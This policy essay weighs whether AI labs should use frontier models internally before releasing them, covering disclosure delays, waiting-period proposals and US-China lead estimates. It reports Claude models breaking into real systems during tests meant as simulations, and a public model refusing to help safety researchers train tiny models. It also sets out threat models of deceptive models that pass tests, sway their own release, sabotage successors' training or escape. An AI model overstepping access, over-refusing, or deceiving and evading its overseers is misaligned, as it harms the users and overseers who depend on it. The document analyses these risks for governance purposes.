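Accidents are harder for labs to time for publicity, but labs may take months to notice them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The model in that case was an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, but the public didn't hear about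 the break-in until September.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, so the delay probably doesn't mean that many more break-ins remain hidden. But it does show that even a lab that is looking for incidents can miss one for more than half a year, and that preparing material for an outside evaluator can reveal one.

Leaks could be faster, since hundreds of people may use a new internal model within days. The anonymous staff who spoke to Axios in November revealed that stronger models existed and why people were worried, but did not say how far ahead the models were.

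California law protects some whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an ordinary researcher might not qualify. Protected employees can report concerns anonymously inside the company, which must update them every month on its investigation. But they might have nothing to report, because a model that makes the lab much faster isn't in itself a danger or a breach of the law. New York's law had no such protections in January 2026.

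Spending on computing power is difficult to hide, especially for a listed company such as Anthropic, which must publish quarterly accounts. Accounts show how much a lab spent on research, but they don't reveal what it discovered. The share of Anthropic's computing that serves customers seems to have fallen since 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that a shift of computing and staff to internal use can show how quickly a lab is automating its research. Such a shift could also mean that the lab is preparing a bigger training run, or that it bought chips faster than it found customers.

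Investors can sometimes learn more from a company's other filings. Before its share sale, Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while its public risk report in August had sounded less certain. A company that sells shares can get into legal trouble for hiding something important to its business, which may make it more candid than a safety law would. OpenAI doesn't have to file such documents because it hasn't listed its shares.

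### Would anyone find out in time?

The table compares how quickly these sources have informed the public.

| Source | Example | Age of the news | What it showed about the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report | Anthropic's August report | Two to seven weeks | Best internal model slightly better than Mythos 5 |
| Evaluators inside the lab | METR's November assessment | One week after the work ended | Speed of progress, with most key evidence missing |
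| Mathematical results | OpenAI's August results from Astra, then unreleased | Not clear | Great skill in one field |
| Incident | Early version of Opus 4.6 | More than seven months | Very little |
| Leak | Axios's November article | Not clear | Stronger models existed |
| Accounts | Anthropic's third quarter | Up to several months | Money spent, not results |

News gets out of date faster when research speeds up. Suppose a lab reports every three months and takes another month to prepare each report. If it starts using a new model just after the period covered by one report, outsiders won't hear about the model for four months. The amount of progress they can miss is:

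**hidden progress = speed of progress × (time between reports + time to prepare a report)**

At the old speed, that is four months' worth of progress. At twice the old speed, which is METR's estimate, it is eight months' worth, and at five times, it is 20. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain goes from Agent-2 to Agent-4 in about eight months, so a regulator who relied on quarterly summaries would receive only two or three along the way.

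Reporting each new model when staff first use it would work much better. An evaluator who already worked at the lab could confirm the report within days, without waiting for a leak or an accident. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the closest existing one to this, but METR did not get to try the unreleased models for its autumn assessment. For the other labs, the public would probably have to rely on leaks and the labs' own announcements.

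### Would followers find out too?

Whatever officials and evaluators learn could also reach followers. California can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and each extra copy adds to the risk of a leak. *Internal Deployment Gaps* treats companies' fears about leaks, security breaches and freedom-of-information laws as legitimate, but argues that AI regulators could adopt protections similar to those of banking, nuclear and drug regulators, which also handle valuable secrets.

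How much a follower gains depends on what kind of information it sees. A description of how a lab uses models to train their successors could save a follower months of experiments. Details of computing budgets might reveal a big training run long before the model is released. A test score helps much less, because it shows what is possible but not how to do it.

Knowing what was possible helped followers a great deal with GPT-3 and o1, because few of them had expected such results. It would probably help less now, because DeepSeek and Moonshot already know that AI can speed up AI research. They could still learn from a report of a sudden jump that a new method existed and was worth looking for. Charnock and colleagues also warn that if a lab disclosed a large shift of computing to internal use, its rivals might feel they had to do the same.

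One proposal is to give the public only summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators or to evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements. Labs could also tell auditors immediately how an internal model is related to the public ones, and tell everyone else after a short delay. Officials mostly need to know the date, the scores and how much the model speeds up research, and a lab can report all of those without describing its methods. If the scores were published three months later, trailing developers would learn little they could use, though by then the lab might already have a better model.

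## Should labs be allowed to use models internally that the public cannot?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei suggested making labs wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help build its successor. Two days later, Patel said he liked the idea but wanted the public to have the model during the wait.

### Reasons to let labs go first

A lab knows who its employees are, can record everything they ask a model to do, and can dismiss anyone who misuses it. It has much less control over millions of customers, and a customer who gets past the safeguards could do serious harm. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei says Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for them.

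Withholding a model also gives defenders time to prepare, as when Mythos Preview's first users fixed software flaws before attackers had a similar tool. A lab's safeguards protect people only until someone releases an open-weight model with the same capabilities, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy. Withholding the lab's model delays that release if open-weight developers need access to it to catch up.

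*Beware delaying public deployment*, from the AI Futures Project, argues against withholding models. But it concedes that the best protection against misuse, at least for the next few years, might be never to release a model that pushes the frontier, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. It adds that a lab would need a lot of discipline to do this and would lose a lot of money.

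A longer lead can also give a lab time for safety work. A lab that is a year ahead can spend six months testing a model and still be first. A lab that serves fewer customers also has spare chips it could use for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its chips among customers, safety research and capabilities research. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving chips from customers to safety research early on cuts that to 51% in the model. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

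The 75% and 25% are assumptions, and Gan's model includes a regulator who allocates the chips. A real lab doesn't have to use its lead or spare chips for safety. If it uses them to make its models more capable, withholding increases the danger the extra time was supposed to reduce.

### Reasons not to

The main argument against withholding is that it keeps a possibly unsafe model from customers while the lab uses it for something riskier, developing a stronger model. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes a scenario in which the first model has goals its developers didn't intend, or serves only a few people at the company, and builds the same goals or loyalties into its successor. By the time the lab considers releasing the successor, it may be able to appear safe in tests, influence the decision about its own release, or escape.

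Patel compares using a model internally while withholding it from the public to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. He argues that a lab has to solve all the problems of public release anyway before it can trust a model to build its successor. If the lab's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, the lab can't trust them to catch one sabotaging the next model's training.

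Patel's argument works better for loss of control than for misuse. A model that follows instructions faithfully might be safe with a few hundred supervised researchers and dangerous with millions of strangers, some of whom want to hurt people. But a model that deceives its own developers is at least as dangerous inside the lab, where it may have access to training code and thousands of chips. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly worry about deceptive models, so Patel has a good answer to their suggestion of keeping the best models internal.

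Withholding also concentrates power. If one company has models far better than anyone else's, its executives can use them for business, politics or hacking, and nobody outside has comparable models to resist with. Mills reports that employees who know about the unreleased models fear that executives will put profit before safety.

The public and the government would also have less time to adapt. When labs release each improvement, people can adjust to it before the next one arrives. If a lab releases nothing for a year and then sells its latest model, people must adjust to a year's progress at once. *Beware delaying public deployment* therefore argues that withholding models reduces misuse in the short term but probably increases it in the long term. It recommends that labs not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

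By that standard, Anthropic's recent decisions are mixed. It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and postponed pretraining the next by at least six weeks. But Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The pause on public releases will last until the classifiers improve. If that takes months, the gap between internal and public models will probably grow.

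### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei is trying to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds its successor, which builds the next, without people intervening or understanding the process. AI already helps with much of a lab's work, so a ban on any AI involvement would be impractical. He instead proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer.

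Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before wider internal use of a new model. Staff can still use the model for safety and security work during that time, and Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). The wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Fourteen days is short, but it is longer than the 24-hour check Anthropic used before giving its staff general access to Mythos Preview.

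A law based on this idea would have to answer several awkward questions:

- **When does the wait begin?** Labs keep training a model for months, so a lab could start the clock with an early version and use the finished one as soon as it was ready.
- **What counts as significantly more capable?** A lab that improved its model a little every week might never trigger the rule.
- **What counts as safety work?** Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also makes it a better researcher.

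A regulator would also need to know what the lab was doing with its chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a lab could get around almost any such rule by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland wants labs to report regularly how they use their computing power, and independent auditors to check the reports.

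### How much time would it buy?

Lifland estimated the rule's effects using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a lab's models, which he calls generous. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI).

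| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians with a wide range of possible outcomes around them. The two sets of estimates agree well, but both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

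The delays are short because the lab keeps working during the wait with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. The delay grows at later milestones, probably because progress is faster by then, so a two-month-old model is further behind the newest one.

A rougher calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) shows how much this matters. Häggström supposes that Anthropic is six model generations from losing control and makes no progress during each 14-day wait. The total delay is then 6 × 14 = 84 days, more than twice the 37 days in the table. He still finds that delay hopelessly inadequate, and thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

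Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A wait of 60 to 90 days wouldn't provide that much time, but a limit on research computing might come closer. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that capping capabilities research at 15% of a lab's computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

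Whether a waiting period or a cap would slow labs more depends partly on why they are speeding up. A waiting period limits only the help that researchers get from the newest AI. If Tadepalli is right that extra chips for experiments explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, a cap would have the larger effect. A cap would also make withholding models more expensive. A lab that could use only 15% of its chips to improve its models would have many more left to serve customers, and would want to offer them its best model.

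Amodei is open to caps on computing but prefers to block the training or deployment of models that lack matching safeguards, because that rewards labs for building safer models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows progress immediately and a waiting period has more lasting benefits.

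### Release first, research later

Amodei's rule limits what a lab does with a new model but doesn't require the lab to release it, so a lab could wait 60 days, use the model for research and never sell it. Under Patel's version, a lab could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been public for at least 90 days. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggested something similar in a footnote in June, for models that can do nearly all of a lab's AI research.

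Suppose a lab finishes training a model on 1 January and needs two months to make it fit for customers.

| Rule | Public gets the model | Lab may use it to build the next one |
|---|---|---|
| None | When the lab chooses, or never | 1 January |
| Amodei's, with a 60-day wait | When the lab chooses, or never | 2 March |
| Patel's | 1 March | 30 May |

In this example, Patel's rule makes the lab wait five months, much longer than the 60 to 90 days that Lifland modelled. The rule would also reverse the usual incentive and discourage internal-only deployment, because the lab can't use the model for research until it has released it. But a lab might rush its safeguards, because every day it spent on them would also delay its research.

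A lab could also release a model in name only, by charging an absurd price or sending most of the difficult requests to an older model. Patel would accept some differences between the internal and public versions. For example, he would let Anthropic use Mythos for AI research only if it also sold Fable to the public. A regulator would have to decide how much weaker the public version could be.

Patel hopes that millions of users would expose a model's problems before it started building its successor. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found most of Patel's essay convincing but doubts that a release without complaints would show that a model is safe for that work. A release can reveal faults, but customers mostly ask for help with things like emails and spreadsheets. A model that behaves well on those tasks could still behave badly when it has a chance to shape the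 next model, especially if it can tell the situations apart.

### Doesn't release help followers?

The most serious objection to Patel's rule is that followers could copy the new model, or use it for their own research, while the lab's own researchers wait. A Chinese developer not bound by American law could use the model from the day of release, 90 days before the lab could use it to develop a successor. *Beware delaying public deployment* says faster AI research elsewhere is plausibly the biggest downside of release. It guesses that the benefits are larger but doesn't estimate the size of either.

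Patel answers that public models could refuse to help with frontier AI research. But such refusals do little to stop distillation, so if distillation helps followers a lot, Patel's rule would shorten the open-weight lag even if the models refused every request for help with that research.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes further. It describes a future in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project's announcement calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, the scenario's list of policies to adopt soon includes a limit on the gap between internal and public models. The reviewer likes this limit. Later in the scenario, the international body that controls AI decides that the models it releases "should be bad at AI research".

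A model that lacks a skill is safer to release than one that refuses to use it, because no prompt can draw out a skill the model doesn't have. But AI research consists largely of programming, mathematics and planning experiments, so a lab might not be able to remove a model's ability to do it without damaging those skills, which customers pay for.

Either approach also weakens the case for release, because the public would learn what the model could do in law or medicine but not how well it could build its successor, which is what people most need to know about a possible takeoff. A lab could comply with a limit on the gap in general ability between its internal and public models even if the internal model was far ahead at AI research. The limit would work better if labs also had to publish the internal model's AI research scores.

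AI 2040 describes a scenario in which all AI research is public and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, so the plan includes helping followers rather than preserving one company's lead. Governments still limit the spread of AI by monitoring computing power and, according to the review, banning more advanced open-weight models. The gap between labs' internal and public models could then be small while open-weight models stayed years behind. A co-author of the scenario replied to the review that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban.

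### Equal access for outside researchers

Some people who work on AI safety outside the labs have asked for a narrower rule that would give outside researchers the same models as the labs' own staff. The labs employ only some of the people who study how to control AI or advise governments about it. As models take over more of the research, outsiders with older models will fall further behind. If the 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's pilot, from a model only four months newer, carries over to safety research, even a short delay in access would put outsiders at a large disadvantage.

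METR needs access to a model to study it and judge whether it is dangerous. A small research group may instead need the model's help with its work, so that it can run as many experiments as a team inside a lab. The filters on public models can interfere with both uses. Some safety researchers say Fable 5 refused to help them train even tiny models, which are useful for studying how training changes a model's behaviour.

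Giving vetted researchers equal access would address part of Patel's concern without helping followers much. A lab could monitor a few dozen organisations more easily than millions of customers, and it could switch off the AI research filter for those organisations, as Anthropic switches off some of Fable 5's safeguards for the partners who use Mythos 5. The waiting period would be a good time to start, because outsiders could examine a new model before the lab used it to help build another.

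But so far labs have chosen their early partners mainly because many people depend on their software, a criterion most safety researchers don't meet. Someone would also have to pay for the chips and decide who counts as a safety researcher, and each new organisation with access would be another place the model could leak from. Equal access for a few groups also wouldn't show the public how capable the models had become. *Beware delaying public deployment* guesses that limited access loses most of the benefits of a full release.

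### Would a rule in one country give the lead away?

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An American law would slow all of them together, but it wouldn't slow companies in China, and Amodei says the American lead over those companies is rarely more than six to twelve months.

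The table applies Lifland's estimates for a wait of 60 to 90 days and assumes that Chinese labs would otherwise reach each milestone exactly six months after American ones. The rows differ in how much of the American delay also slows China.

| Share of the delay that also affects China | Lead at full automation of AI research | Lead at automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 1 to 2.5 months |
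| Half | 5 months | 3.5 to 4.25 months |
| All | 6 months | 6 months |

Slowing American labs would probably slow Chinese labs at least a little. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese labs would have weaker models to distill and worse methods to steal. The size of this effect, like the effect of withholding models, depends on how much Chinese labs copy. If they mostly copy, the United States would lose little of its lead during a waiting period, but if they mostly do their own research, it could lose most of a six-month lead by the second milestone.

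Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States could slow down and then make up the lost time because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, the country with more chips will in effect have more researchers. But American chips are divided among competing companies. If five labs shared them equally and China pooled all of its own, each American lab would have only 1.8 times as much computing power as China. Parrack considers this objection and the possibility that export controls fail.

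*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, more than any American lead could cover. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an agreement with China. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe.

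Mowshowitz mainly criticizes Amodei's reason for staying in front. Amodei says that Anthropic can push other companies towards safer practices, which he calls a "race to the top", and that it has more influence when it leads. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to set this example, which makes its competitors race too, and that even the safety standards at Anthropic's "top" are still far too low. He also complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small.

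Amodei concedes that a company can have this influence without being in front, though less of it. He says that when recruits tell competitors they chose Anthropic for its safety practices, the competitors copy those practices. A company with the second-best model could also attract people for this reason, so Anthropic could probably wait much longer than 14 days and still keep much of its influence.
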